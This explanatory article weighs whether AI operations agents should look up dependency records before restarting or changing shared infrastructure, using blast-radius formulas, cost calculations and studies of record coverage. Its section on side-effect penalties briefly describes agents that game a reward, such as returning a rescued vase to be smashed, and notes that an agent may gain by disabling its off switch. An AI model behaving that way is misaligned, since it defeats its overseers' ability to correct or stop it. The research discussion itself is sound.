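# Whether AI operations agents should map system dependencies before acting on shared infrastructure

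## Shared infrastructure, dependency records and repair agents

An operations agent is an AI system that can inspect and change a live computer system. Most are large language models with access to the tools of site reliability engineering (SRE), the work of keeping online services available. These tools include log searches, charts of load and errors, and commands that restart or reconfigure programs. When a service fails, the agent looks for the fault and carries out a remediation action, a change meant to end or ease the incident. Much of what it can change is shared infrastructure, components that several services, teams or customers rely on. A repair to a shared database can cut off programs that were working well and were not named in any alert. Organisations keep records of which components depend on which others, and designers of operations agents disagree about how much an agent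 should have to consult these records before it acts.

### From alert to repair

An incident usually starts with an alert, an automatic message that a measurement such as the share of failed requests has crossed a limit. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes how agents at Google respond. One group of agents, with read-only access, gathers measurements, logs, recent software changes, dependency graphs and similar past incidents within about two minutes. Another agent, AI Operator, follows several lines of investigation at once, settles on a root cause and chooses a remediation action. A person must approve the action if the operation is critical, but the agent acts alone in minor incidents. It then waits for a fixed period and, if the alert has not cleared, investigates again and tries something else. If it cannot find the cause, or the case is outside its safe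 operating limits, it hands the incident and its investigation history to a human engineer.

How much an agent can do depends on its tools. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), a set of 90 repair problems on a live test system, lets the agent run any command in kubectl, the control program of Kubernetes, which many companies use to run software across a cluster of machines. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) offers 19 fixed tools instead. The ones that change the system cover restarts, scaling, rollbacks to an earlier version, configuration changes, feature flags (switches that turn part of a program on or off) and patches to source code. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) allows only five types of action, each with an explicit target. A short list makes a dependency check easier because a program can read "restart, database" and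 look up the database, whereas a free-form command may affect components that it doesn't name.

Human engineers still do most of this work, and agents inherit their habits. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) classified severe incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services by what ended them. *An Empirical Study of Automation Gaps in LLM Serving Systems* (Ranganathan, Ma and colleagues) did the same for 156 severe incidents on a platform that runs language models for customers.

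| What ended the incident | Microsoft generative AI services | Language-model platform, April–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery without a technical change | 19.7% | 48.1% |
| Rollback | 15.2% | no separate category |
| Configuration fix | 13.0% | under "hotfix" |
| Code fix | 7.6% | under "hotfix" |
| Hotfix (code or configuration) | no separate category | 28.2% |
| More capacity | 6.3% | 9.6% |
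| Restart | 3.1% (includes rebuilds) | 9.0% |
| Shift of traffic to a healthy component | 2.7% | 4.5% |
| Improvised fix for the case at hand | 22.4% | no separate category |
| Fix by a customer or partner | 10.0% | no separate category |
| Deletion of a faulty deployment | no separate category | 0.6% |

The categories match only roughly, and both samples come from AI services. Chen and colleagues found that improvised fixes ended 54.7% of incidents in Microsoft's other cloud services. The top row still matters for agent design because nearly half of the severe incidents on the language-model platform needed no technical change, although an engineer had to confirm this each time. An agent that responded to every alert with a restart would have put shared components at risk for no benefit in those cases. Deference, which means choosing to gather evidence, ask, wait or hand over instead of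 acting, is an ordinary part of the job.

### Which way harm travels

A small online shop might have a front end (the pages customers see) that calls a checkout service, which reads and writes a database. A reporting service and a nightly billing job might use the same database. Each of these links is a dependency, meaning that one component needs another to work. The component that needs the other is the dependent, so checkout is a dependent of the database, and the front end is a dependent of checkout. A dependency graph records components as nodes and dependencies as arrows. Here, each arrow runs from the dependent to the component it needs, which is also the direction in which calls travel.

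Suppose checkout is slow and an agent considers restarting the database. While the database is down, checkout and reporting stop working, as does billing if it is night, and the front end can't take orders because checkout is down. The harm spreads against the direction of the arrows, so to foresee it the agent must list every component from which a chain of arrows leads to the database. If it instead follows the arrows out of the database, it gets an empty list, because the database calls nothing, and it may wrongly conclude that the restart is safe.

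| Component to restart | Lookup along the calls (wrong) | Lookup against the calls (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Front end | checkout, database | none |
| Checkout | database | front end |
| Reporting | database | none |
| Billing job | database | none |
| Database | none | checkout, reporting, billing job, front end |

The wrong lookup approves the one restart that can stop the whole shop, and it warns about restarting the front end even though no other component depends on the front end.

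The right-hand column gives the blast radius of each restart, meaning the components it could harm. Collateral damage is harm to components that were healthy before the action. Checkout was already unhealthy, so the collateral damage here falls on reporting and billing. An agent can cause collateral damage even when it works on the correct component. Tian and colleagues count an action as risky if it goes beyond the services that the original fault could affect, or if it breaks an explicit safety rule. By that measure, restarting the shop's database to fix a database fault is in scope, even if it stops the night's billing run.

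Research on fault-finding relies on the same pattern. An example in *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (2026) follows one order through a shop built from microservices, small programs that call one another over a network. A delay in the payment service spreads back through each caller to the page the customer sees. *eIRWR* (2026), which presents a method for ranking suspected causes after a failure, describes cascading failures as spreading from the called service to its callers, and notes that a table showing only which services communicate does not capture this.

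A formula for blast radius inherits the problem. Cai and colleagues score an action $a$ on a target service as

$$B(a) = \sum_{s \in N} w(s)\, p(s \mid a)$$

where $N$ is the set of services that one can reach from the target in at most three steps through the graph, $w(s)$ is a weight for the traffic of service $s$, and $p(s \mid a)$ is the estimated probability that the action degrades it. From this they compute a "rollback confidence",

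$$RC(a) = 1 - \frac{B(a)}{B_{\max}}\,(1 - r)$$

where $B_{\max}$ is the largest blast radius among the candidate actions and $r$ stands for reversibility: how surely and quickly one can undo an action of that type. They put $r$ at 0.90 for a configuration rollback and 0.10 for a restart. By default the agent may act alone when the result is 0.6 or more.

The paper does not specify which way the graph's edges point, and the direction determines the outcome for the shop. If edges point from the dependent to the thing it needs, nothing is reachable from the database, so $B$ is zero (leaving out the target itself) and the restart scores a perfect 1 as long as some other candidate scores above zero. If they point the other way, the restart probably has the largest blast radius of any candidate, in which case its confidence falls to 0.10 and a person has to review it.

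This mistake is easy to make because engineers use "upstream" and "downstream" without agreeing on which is which. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026), which presents a design for safe restarts, uses "downstream" for the services that a service calls. Company equipment registers often use it for the items that rely on an asset. Someone who asks for everything downstream of the shop's database would therefore get no components under the paper's definition and four under the register's.

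Harm sometimes spreads from a calling service to the service it calls. The survey *Anomaly Detection and Failure Root Cause Analysis in (Micro)Service-Based Cloud Applications* (2021) describes a method that searches from called service to caller for delays and errors, but from caller to called service for abnormal traffic volumes. Some repairs produce such volumes. If an agent triples the number of checkout instances, the database may receive more queries than it can serve, disrupting reporting and billing even though neither depends on checkout. Retries can have the same effect. Clark and colleagues created a failure in which services gave up on a call after 50 milliseconds and retried up to 30 times. Under heavy load, a brief strain on the processors triggered a storm of retries that continued after the strain had passed.

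Services can also harm each other without any calls between them. *Complexity at Scale* (2025), an analysis of Alibaba's systems, points out that services sharing a machine can starve one another of resources. *Which Types of Heterogeneity Matter for Root Cause Localization in Microservice Systems?* (2026) reports that faults spread mostly from a service to the machine it runs on, and less often between services. Some mechanisms also keep harm from spreading. For example, a circuit breaker returns a stored or default answer when a called service times out, so the user's request still succeeds. The list of dependents is the right place to start for a restart or a shutdown, though it may overstate the damage. For scaling or a traffic shift, the list leaves out the components that will receive the extra load and everything that depends on them.

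### Where the records come from

A large company's systems have too many dependencies for anyone to remember, so an agent has to look them up. A configuration management database (CMDB) is an organisation's register of its hardware, software and the relations among them. Staff enter some items by hand, discovery programs find others, and many registers also draw on existing databases such as the list of purchased equipment.

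A service mesh is a network layer that carries calls between services, usually through a small relay program beside each one. Because it carries the calls, the mesh can also record which services call which others.

The third source is a dependency graph built from traces. A trace is the recorded path of one request through the services that handled it. Each service adds an entry that identifies the call it is answering, and software joins the entries from many requests into a graph. *Rebooting Microreboot* builds its graph from the traces of a chosen period and marks services with many callers, so that traffic is drained from them before a restart.

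These records can show the same dependency in opposite directions. A trace graph points from the calling service to the called one, while a CMDB may hold the entry "database is a component of the shop", which points the other way. The records can also differ on whether the billing job appears at all. The CMDB lists it if somebody registered it, the mesh shows it if its database connection runs through a relay, and the trace graph shows it if the job contains tracing code and ran during the chosen period. An agent that builds its graph at three in the afternoon from the last hour of traces will find two direct dependents of the database instead of three, because the billing job did not run in that hour.

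Newer discovery methods do not obviously close that gap. *Zero-Instrumentation Dependency Discovery for Guided Microservice Migration Using eBPF* (2026) describes a method that needs no tracing code because it monitors events in the kernel, the core of the operating system. In three minutes, the method found a test application's 20 services and 32 links. But the load was constant, and the paper gives no evidence on whether the method finds rarely used links.

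### Three positions

One position is that an agent should consult the records before every remediation action. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes a network operations design that does this. Before any repair, the system checks which services and customers would suffer if the action went wrong, whether enough spare equipment exists to cover the loss of the device, and whether other work in progress could make matters worse. It blocks any action above a set blast radius and passes it to a human. *AI in SRE*, by Malesevic and Heiser, reports that agents at Google use topology and dependency data before they form hypotheses or propose a repair. An opinion piece from CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, argues that companies should build the dependency graph before they deploy any agents, but its evidence is thin, consisting of a day of conversations with engineers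 at an event in Bengaluru. The advantage of checking every time is that an agent never has to judge whether a case is safe enough to skip the check. However, it delays the response to every incident, and a lookup in an incomplete record can return the same false all-clear as a lookup in the wrong direction.

Others would have agents check dependencies more thoroughly when an action is riskier. An O'Reilly article produced with Google recommends "generic mitigations", such as rolling back a release or draining traffic from a broken copy of a service, because engineers can use them before fully understanding an outage, and users suffer for as long as the investigation lasts. The article acknowledges that nobody knows the knock-on effects of such a measure until they have used it for real, so it recommends regular practice.

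*Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026) gives a worked example of how an agent might judge risk more finely than a fixed rulebook does. A network fault has cut off part of a payment service. The rulebook would restart the service, which could corrupt payments in progress and disturb six other services. The proposed policy rejects the restart because its irreversibility score of 0.59 exceeds the limit of 0.55. Draining the connections passes every limit, so the agent does that without asking, and the incident ends in 52 seconds.

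One case proves little, and the system in this one still used dependency records, only earlier, because the policy's estimate of blast radius comes from a model trained on a service graph. A rule that skips the lookup entirely for low-risk actions needs some sign of risk that does not come from the records. The type of action isn't enough, because restarting reporting and restarting the database in the shop are the same type of action but carry different risks.

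The third position is to design the system around the agent so that the agent's ignorance does little harm. Papapanagiotou and colleagues require that no infrastructure tool be able to take down production by itself, whether a person or an agent calls it. The shop could keep a second copy of the database that takes over during a restart, and a billing job that resumes where it stopped. An agent that had never heard of the billing job could then restart the database at midnight, and the company would lose only a few minutes. Such protection costs money, and some of it needs the same information that the agent lacks. Google's safety layer checks for spare capacity before it lets an agent move traffic, and the white paper lists accurate dependency graphs among the data that AI operations need. Operators can combine all three approaches, as Google does, but there is disagreement about which one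 they should rely on when the others fail.

Post-mortems, the written accounts of incidents, their causes and the response, are the most direct evidence on this question. If the damaged component was in the records but nobody checked them, a compulsory lookup would have helped. If it was missing from the records, the lookup would have given false comfort, and the money would have been better spent on a second database. The case for matching the lookup to the risk depends on how much outage time a lookup adds and how well an action's type and reversibility predict the damage it does. If most damage came from actions that looked harmless, a risk-based rule would skip the lookup when it was most needed.

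Experiments can separate the effect of dependency records from the effects of isolation and undo, which post-mortems do not. Researchers can run the same agent on the same faults, with and without dependency records and with and without isolation and undo, and count both recoveries and collateral damage. A compulsory lookup is justified if the agent does less damage with records and still repairs about as many faults. If isolation and undo reduce damage as much without records, or if agents look up the dependents and then restart the database anyway, the money is better spent on building safeguards into the system.

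## When a dependency lookup is worth the delay

A dependency lookup slightly prolongs an outage but may prevent damage, so an agent can weigh the delay against the value of the information. In decision theory, the value of information is how much it improves the decision that follows. *Value of Information* (2026) uses this idea, which dates from the 1960s, to determine when a language-model agent should ask its user a question before acting. The same calculation applies when the agent consults a dependency record.

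### Acting, looking and handing over

Suppose again that an agent wants to restart the shop's database. Let $p$ be the chance that the restart harms a dependent the agent doesn't know about, and $H$ the loss if it does. Handing over to an engineer costs $A$, mostly because the outage continues while the engineer gets to a keyboard and reads up on the case. The outage costs $c$ per minute, and the lookup takes $t$ minutes. If a harmful dependency exists, the record shows it with probability $q$. If none exists, the record gives a false alarm with probability $f$. If the agent does the lookup first, it hands over after a warning and restarts otherwise. Suppose also that the restart would fix the fault and that the engineer would avoid the damage.

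Acting blind costs $pH$ on average. Looking first costs

$$ct + pqA + p(1-q)H + (1-p)fA$$

where the terms stand for the delay, handovers after true warnings, damage that the record missed, and handovers after false alarms. Looking is cheaper than acting blind when

$$pq(H - A) > ct + (1-p)fA$$

The left side is the loss avoided through true warnings, each of which replaces a loss of $H$ with a loss of $A$. The right side is the loss from the delay and the needless handovers.

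The agent could also hand over every time, at a cost of $A$. Looking beats that policy when

$$ct + p(1-q)(H - A) < (1-p)(1-f)A$$

so the handovers it saves in harmless cases must outweigh the delay and the extra damage from missed dependencies.

In an invented example, with sums in dollars, $p$ is 0.04, $H$ is 200,000, $A$ is 10,000, $q$ is 0.7 and $f$ is 0.1. The outage costs 500 a minute and the lookup takes two minutes, so $ct$ is 1,000.

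| What happens after the lookup | Chance | Cost if it happens | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful dependency, record warns | 2.8% | 10,000 | 280 |
| Harmful dependency, record is clean | 1.2% | 200,000 | 2,400 |
| No harmful dependency, record warns | 9.6% | 10,000 | 960 |
| No harmful dependency, record is clean | 86.4% | 0 | 0 |
| Delay | always | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Looking first costs 4,640 on average, against 8,000 for acting blind and 10,000 for always handing over. More than half of the 4,640 comes from the 1.2% of cases in which the record misses the danger. Bayes' rule gives the risk that remains after a clean lookup:

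$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q) + (1-p)(1-f)} = \frac{0.012}{0.876} \approx 1.4\%$$

If the lookup gives no warning, the risk falls from 4% to 1.4%, which still means an expected loss of about 2,700 per restart. A warning raises the risk to about 23%. More than three in four warnings are therefore false, but handing over is still right because the expected loss from a restart after a warning is about 45,000.

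### When a warning changes nothing

If $H$ is only 20,000, acting blind costs 800 and looking first costs 2,480. Even an instant lookup would leave a cost of 1,480, because the agent hands over when it sees a warning. Restarting anyway would cost about 4,500 on average, less than half as much as a handover, so the agent should restart whatever the record shows.

Information that can't change the action is worth nothing. In *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, Horvitz and Barry (2013) use this principle to help choose what flight engineers at NASA's Mission Control should see on their screens. They compare the actions an engineer would choose with and without extra data, judging both by everything the computer knows. They also account for the time it takes to read the data, because an engineer who suspected a fault during a Space Shuttle engine burn had little time to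 decide. Continuing the burn could destroy the engine, and stopping too early could force the orbiter down in the ocean. In the shop, a warning should change the agent's action only if $H$ is above about 44,000, and the two-minute lookup is worth the delay only if $H$ is above 80,000.

*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tests a similar skill in language-model agents. The agent helps a person with a planning problem but lacks some facts that only the person knows. A solver computes how much each fact could change the best plan, and a good agent asks only for the few that matter. By that standard, an operations agent should look up the dependents of the components it might restart, without mapping the rest of the system.

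Doctors face the same choice when they decide whether to test before treating. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, test between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one. In the shop, $p$ is the chance of harm, so the agent should act when $p$ is low and hold back when it is high. With $H$ at 200,000, the agent should restart at once if $p$ is below 1.5%, look first if it is between 1.5% and about 12%, and hand over without looking if it is higher.

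Few operators know $p$ that precisely, and one who can only place it between 1% and 15% could defend any of the three choices. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) finds that language-model agents need calibrated starting probabilities, ones that match how often things happen, to weigh the time and effort of exploring against their uncertainty. Vague probabilities also weaken a classic argument for looking first. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a rational agent never does worse by accepting free evidence before it decides, but *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2015) shows that the theorem fails under plausible decision rules if the agent's beliefs are imprecise. An operator would narrow the range by counting how many of its own past restarts broke something else.

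The error rates $q$ and $f$ depend on what counts as a warning. In Alibaba's traces, according to *Rebooting Microreboot*, restarting one service affects a median of 8 services and at most 177. An agent that treated every dependent as a warning would stop before most restarts. As $f$ approaches 1, the average cost of looking rises to 13,280, which is worse than always handing over. The agent needs a cut-off, such as a minimum number of calls per minute, and should set it lower when more is at stake. Mungan makes a similar point about medical tests with graded results in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, showing that the best cut-off varies with the starting probability and that a model that ignores this recommends too little testing. The formula above may also undervalue lookups because it keeps $q$ and $f$ fixed.

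### Undo and cached maps

Reversibility lowers $H$. If a bad action does $h$ of damage per minute, then

$$H = h\,(t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{undo}}) + U + L$$

where the two times are how long the agent takes to notice the harm and to undo the action, $U$ is the cost of undoing it, and $L$ is the damage that nobody can undo. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions by these last two terms. An action that changes nothing needs no undoing. A reversible action costs whatever its exact inverse costs, usually little. A compensable action has no exact inverse, so the agent must pay for a repair, and an irreversible one leaves its effect for good. Once the agent has acted, a better model or prompt can't reduce these costs. Operators can reduce them only by changing the tools or the workflow, for example by adding an undo command or putting irreversible steps last.

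Suppose a traffic shift harms billing at 4,000 a minute. If the agent notices and reverses it within five minutes, $H$ is at most 20,000 and the lookup isn't worth the delay. If that takes more than twenty minutes, $H$ exceeds 80,000 and the lookup is worth it. Slow detection is likely here because the agent has no reason to watch a dependent it doesn't know about. A billing job that fails at midnight may raise no alarm until morning. A restart is even harder to reverse than a traffic shift. *Rebooting Microreboot* classes it as safe to repeat, but repeating it does not recover the requests lost the first time.

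A map cached before the incident reduces $t$ almost to zero but may be out of date. In the case where $H$ is 200,000, avoiding the delay of 1,000 makes up for a drop in $q$ from 0.70 to about 0.57, if $f$ stays the same. How quickly a map goes out of date depends on the system. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* warns that its learned risk estimates may need regular updates where the service graph changes within minutes.

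A fresh dependency lookup may be fast enough that the delay hardly matters. On traces from 5,459 Alibaba services, *Rebooting Microreboot* reports a method that identified which services to restart together in a median of 3.1 milliseconds, and in 21 milliseconds at the 99th percentile. The language model's reasoning took about 13 seconds. If each minute of delay costs $500, the 21-millisecond lookup costs less than 20 cents and the reasoning about $108. The method found 94% of the dependencies in a small test application, but it searched in the direction of the calls, which is the wrong direction for a restart. With half of the traces sampled, only 46% of the links were visible.

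### The objection from urgency

The O'Reilly article recommends mitigating before investigating because every minute spent on a lookup prolongs the outage. *Lessons Learned from Two Decades of Site Reliability Engineering*, by Walcer, Guliani and colleagues, likewise recommends that automation sometimes act first and leave the cause for later, if a clear signal identifies the failure. Its example is a six-day network outage at Google in 2023 that affected an estimated 70% of services. Google Cloud uses the term "Bad Customer Minutes" for what accumulates during such a delay, which is roughly what $ct$ measures.

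That product assumes every minute of delay does the same harm. Horvitz and Seiver (2013), in *Time-Critical Action*, distinguish urgency, where the loss grows with each moment of delay, from a deadline, before which delay does almost no harm. If a database's disk will fill up in ten minutes, there is time for a two-minute lookup. They also account for what the system does by default during the delay. Kubernetes brings some crashed services back within about ten seconds, while in other failures retries pile up and make the problem worse.

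The usual reply to the objection is that the lookup can run during diagnosis, as Papapanagiotou and colleagues report from Google. If the lookup takes $t$ minutes and diagnosis takes $d$, the lookup adds only $\max(0, t - d)$ minutes. The agent doesn't yet know which component it will restart, but it can look up every suspect. This helps less with standard mitigations that need little diagnosis. Even for those, according to the O'Reilly article, an engineer must still know what kind of failure it is. An operator can also compute the dependents of a few standard actions in advance.

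Running the lookup in parallel only partly answers the objection, because a severe outage also makes handing over more expensive. Suppose the outage costs ten times as much per minute and $A$ rises to 100,000. Looking first then costs 14,800 even if the lookup is instant, while restarting without a lookup still costs 8,000. The agent should restart at once, even after a warning, because the expected damage of 45,000 is less than the cost of waiting for an engineer.

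Walcer and colleagues state this as a rule: the riskiness of a mitigation should scale with the severity of the outage. They learned it from a fifteen-minute YouTube outage in 2016, when a risky attempt to shed load failed to fix the fault and set off a cascading failure. The rule permits risky action in a severe outage, but a lookup can still help if its warning leads the agent to a step that costs less than a handover, such as pausing the billing job before restarting the database. If this step cost 5,000 and removed the danger, an instant lookup would lower the average cost to 3,020.

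### Penalising side effects

An older line of AI safety research tries to limit collateral damage without any list of what might break. It comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward for the task:

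$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the reward for action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $s'$ is a baseline state for comparison, $d$ measures how far the world has moved from it, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Their measure, relative reachability, is

$$d(s; s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \max\big(R(s'; x) - R(s; x),\, 0\big)$$

where $S$ is the set of all states and $R(s; x)$ expresses how easily the agent can get from $s$ to $x$. Breaking a vase puts every state with an intact vase out of reach, and breaking a hundred vases costs more than breaking one. The designer never has to mention vases.

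The choice of baseline changes how an agent behaves. When Krakovna and colleagues compared the world with its starting state, an agent in a simulated sushi restaurant took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating is irreversible. When they compared it with a world in which the agent had never acted, an agent rescued a vase from a belt, collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt, where it would be smashed. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step avoided both problems.

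Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure the change in what the agent could still achieve. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals $R_i$ and computes

$$\text{Penalty}(s, a) = \sum_i \big|Q_{R_i}(s, a) - Q_{R_i}(s, \varnothing)\big|$$

where $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is how well the agent could pursue goal $i$ after action $a$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. The goals can be random. Damage tends to get in the way of many goals at once, and in small grid worlds five random goals were enough to discourage side effects.

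An agent trained this way might avoid restarting the shop's database simply because the restart closes off so many possibilities, but it would need some way to predict them. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect model of the environment, and they write that the exact measure is intractable beyond grid worlds. A simulator that correctly predicts that a restart will stop billing already contains the missing dependency. One version of Turner and colleagues' method learns without a simulator, but it took 6,000 practice episodes in each tiny grid, 4,000 of them with random actions. An operator could allow that only on a test copy of the shop, which would lack the billing job unless somebody had thought to copy it. The version without a simulator also failed the test in which the harm came after a delay, and the harm would be delayed in the shop too if an afternoon change broke the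 midnight billing run.

The agent must also be able to observe billing, or none of its random goals will reflect the loss. Doing nothing is also a poor baseline during an outage. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. The car would crash if the agent did nothing, so the agent is not penalised for spilling coffee in it. Likewise, if the whole shop is about to fail, an agent can take down billing without penalty. Turner and colleagues' penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, so it can penalise an agent for restoring checkout. They chose this deliberately, because an agent penalised only for losses may gain by disabling its own off switch.

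*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that researchers have mostly studied side effects in language-model agents by testing finished models. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tried a penalty on agents that do favours for one another, some of which damage an absent team's work. The share of these risky favours that did harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the agents also granted fewer requests, 70.5% instead of 77.5%. The penalty applied specifically to harm to the absent team, so the experimenters supplied knowledge that the general methods try to do without. They also tried automatic tests that traced each breakage to the code responsible, and the results suggest that this feedback can help agents keep granting favours in safer ways. In the shop, such a test would have to run on a copy of the system to catch a breakage before it caused a billing run to fail.

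## What dependency records miss and how the gaps are found

A lookup protects the shop's billing job only if the record lists that job. The cost calculation above set $q$, the chance that the record shows a harmful dependency, at 0.7, but in practice $q$ depends on how the record was built. Each edge, or arrow in a dependency graph, is there because a person declared it or a program detected traffic. If neither happened, the edge is missing, and an agent reading the record can't tell whether the dependency is unrecorded or doesn't exist.

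### How an edge enters each record

People have to keep much of a CMDB up to date. A programmer can make a service depend on a database with one new line of code, but somebody still has to remember to add that dependency to the CMDB. Entries for retired services can also remain. An operator can estimate how many entries are false by picking 100 at random and checking each with its owner. Missing entries are harder to count because nobody can draw a sample of them. An error rate from one company would also be of little use to another, since accuracy depends on how carefully staff maintain the CMDB.

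Infrastructure code consists of files that programs use to set up servers, networks and services. These files show a dependency when one component's settings contain another's address or the name of its password. They are good for finding scheduled jobs, because even a job that runs once a month has an entry. They are less useful for showing how a program behaves while it runs. *Evaluating Asynchronous Semantics in Trace-Discovered Resilience Models* (2025), a study of a demonstration shop called the OpenTelemetry Demo, warns that infrastructure code may miss retries, fallbacks and background jobs. A background task that a program starts inside itself has no entry of its own.

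A service mesh records a dependency when a call passes through one of its relays. Landau, Blanken and colleagues point out in *Seeing Through NAT with Ripple* (2025) that any service without a relay leaves a blind spot. A billing job on an old server outside the cluster, for example, would normally have no relay. Operators also have reasons to leave some services out of the mesh. Landau and colleagues cite measurements in which a mesh increased processor use by up to 92% and response times by up to 185%.

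Network flow logs list connections, with the protocol and the address and port at each end. Some newer tools collect similar data through eBPF, the kind of kernel monitoring described earlier. Both methods work without changes to the services, so they can cover old programs that nobody wants to modify. However, it is hard to tell which service is behind an address. Network address translation (NAT) rewrites addresses along the way, for example so that many containers can share their host's address. The log may then show that a machine contacted the database, but not which program on it did.

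Traces need the most support from the software. The calling service has to pass on the request's identifier, the services involved need tracing code, and the tracing system has to keep the result. *Backstitch* (Dang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the identifier gets lost at a large short-video platform. A program puts a task in a queue without the identifier. When a worker picks up the task and calls another service, the call looks like the start of a new request. Users notice nothing because the work still gets done. In July 2025, 673 of the platform's 1,133 services had at least one such break.

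| Record | What puts an edge in it | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| CMDB | An entry by hand, a discovery program or an import | Changes that nobody registered |
| Infrastructure code | A reference in a settings file | Addresses chosen at run time, changes made by hand, fallbacks |
| Service mesh | A call through a relay | Services without relays, traffic that bypasses them |
| Network flow log | A connection between two addresses | Services behind translated addresses, links without recent traffic |
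| Traces | A request that keeps its identifier and whose trace the system stores | Services without tracing code, lost identifiers, requests outside the sample |

### Dependencies that several records miss

*Lifting the veil on Meta's microservice architecture* (Huye, Shkuro and Sambasivan, 2023) reports that the most widely used service in Meta's systems was a vault that stores passwords and keys for other services, and that 14,084 services called it. A program that fetches its password only at startup may go months without contacting such a vault, so records of recent traffic miss the dependency. Restarting the vault then looks harmless until another program has to start and can't get its password. Shared passwords also hide dependents. If reporting and billing log in to the shop's database with the same account, the database's login records show one user, and an agent that changes the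 password to shut out a faulty reporting service also shuts out billing.

Nearly every service also depends on DNS, the system that turns names into addresses, but few dependency graphs show it. Programs reuse a DNS answer for a while, so many programs that depend on a DNS server won't have contacted it in the minutes before a restart. Most DNS queries also use UDP, a protocol without lasting connections, and the discovery tool that Landau and colleagues built handles only TCP.

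If an online shop's checkout calls a card-payment company, the shop's records show only that company's address, not whether it relies on the same cloud data centre as the shop. Outsiders can also depend on the shop's systems. A business customer's script that downloads invoices every Monday may appear in the records only as an unfamiliar address, or not at all.

Some dependencies involve no call between the two parties. Reporting needs the orders that checkout writes to the database, but the two services never contact each other. In the shop's graph, both have arrows to the database, and a lookup of checkout's dependents returns only the front end. If an agent rolls checkout back to a version that writes orders in an older format, the rollback can break that night's reports, and the graph won't show that risk even though it includes every call.

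Message queues complicate the direction of edges in a dependency graph. In the OpenTelemetry Demo, checkout sends orders through Kafka, a message broker, to an accounting service and a fraud-detection service. *Evaluating Asynchronous Semantics in Trace-Discovered Resilience Models* draws these edges in the direction the messages travel, from checkout to Kafka and from Kafka to the other two services. Accounting and fraud detection depend on Kafka to receive orders, but the arrows point towards them. For ordinary calls, an agent can find what depends on a service by following the arrows backwards. Doing that from Kafka would find checkout but miss accounting and fraud detection, so the agent has to treat message edges separately.

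Call graphs also leave out shared machines, so *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) allows for faults passing through shared physical resources when it maps how they spread in 500 test cases.

### Measured coverage

Landau and colleagues tested four discovery tools, including their own, Ripple, on three test applications with 16, 25 and 34 known dependencies. They ran each application without address translation, with translation on the host machines, and with further translation at the cloud provider's gateway. The table gives the range across the three applications.

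| Tool | Dependencies found, no translation | Translation on the hosts | Translation at the gateway too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caretta | 79–100% | 0% | 0% |
| Coroot | 79–100% | 75–88% | 0–19% |
| DeepFlow | 52–100% | 0% | 0% |
| Ripple | 71–100% | 71–100% | 71–100% |

A change in the network can thus take a tool's results from nearly complete to empty, even though the services and their dependencies stay the same. Coroot also reported false dependencies in the gateway set-up, where only 24% of those it listed for the application with 34 dependencies were real. No tool found more than 79% of that application's dependencies in any set-up, because the known list included some that carried no traffic during the test. Ripple found three fewer than the best tools because it followed traffic outward from one process and never reached three groups of services unconnected to it.

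Dependencies are often easier to find in test traffic than in real traffic. In the test from *Zero-Instrumentation Dependency Discovery for Guided Microservice Migration Using eBPF*, most of the busiest links carried 85 or 86 calls, whereas real systems have many links that carry far fewer.

Krasnovsky (2026), in *Model Discovery for Virtual Chaos Engineering with Incomplete Tracing*, tested whether the observations were enough to build a model of one operation, such as checkout, and predict whether it would survive a failure. With the applications' own tracing switched off, OpenTelemetry's eBPF tool supplied the necessary edges for all seven operations in two test applications, in each of three repetitions. Coroot and DeepFlow did not supply enough for any of them. Landau and colleagues' better results for those two tools are consistent with this because they tested only which services communicate,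 while Krasnovsky's harder test required matching particular calls and entry points. In a third application, whose services exchange messages in a binary format, none of the three tools supplied enough.

Even a successful model could lack the link that matters most for a repair. In the OpenTelemetry Demo, the eBPF data did not identify the link between the product catalogue and its database. Krasnovsky could predict what would happen to checkout if copies of the catalogue failed, but not if the database failed. An agent deciding whether to restart that database would need to know about this link.

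Krasnovsky's results for partial tracing show that combining sources, as is commonly advised, can require matching calls between them. When only some of the demo shop's services had tracing, the application traces, the eBPF data, and a graph that simply pooled the two were each insufficient. Some calls appeared in one source while the calls that had caused them appeared in the other. Once he matched calls across the two sources, all nine test cases had the edges they needed.

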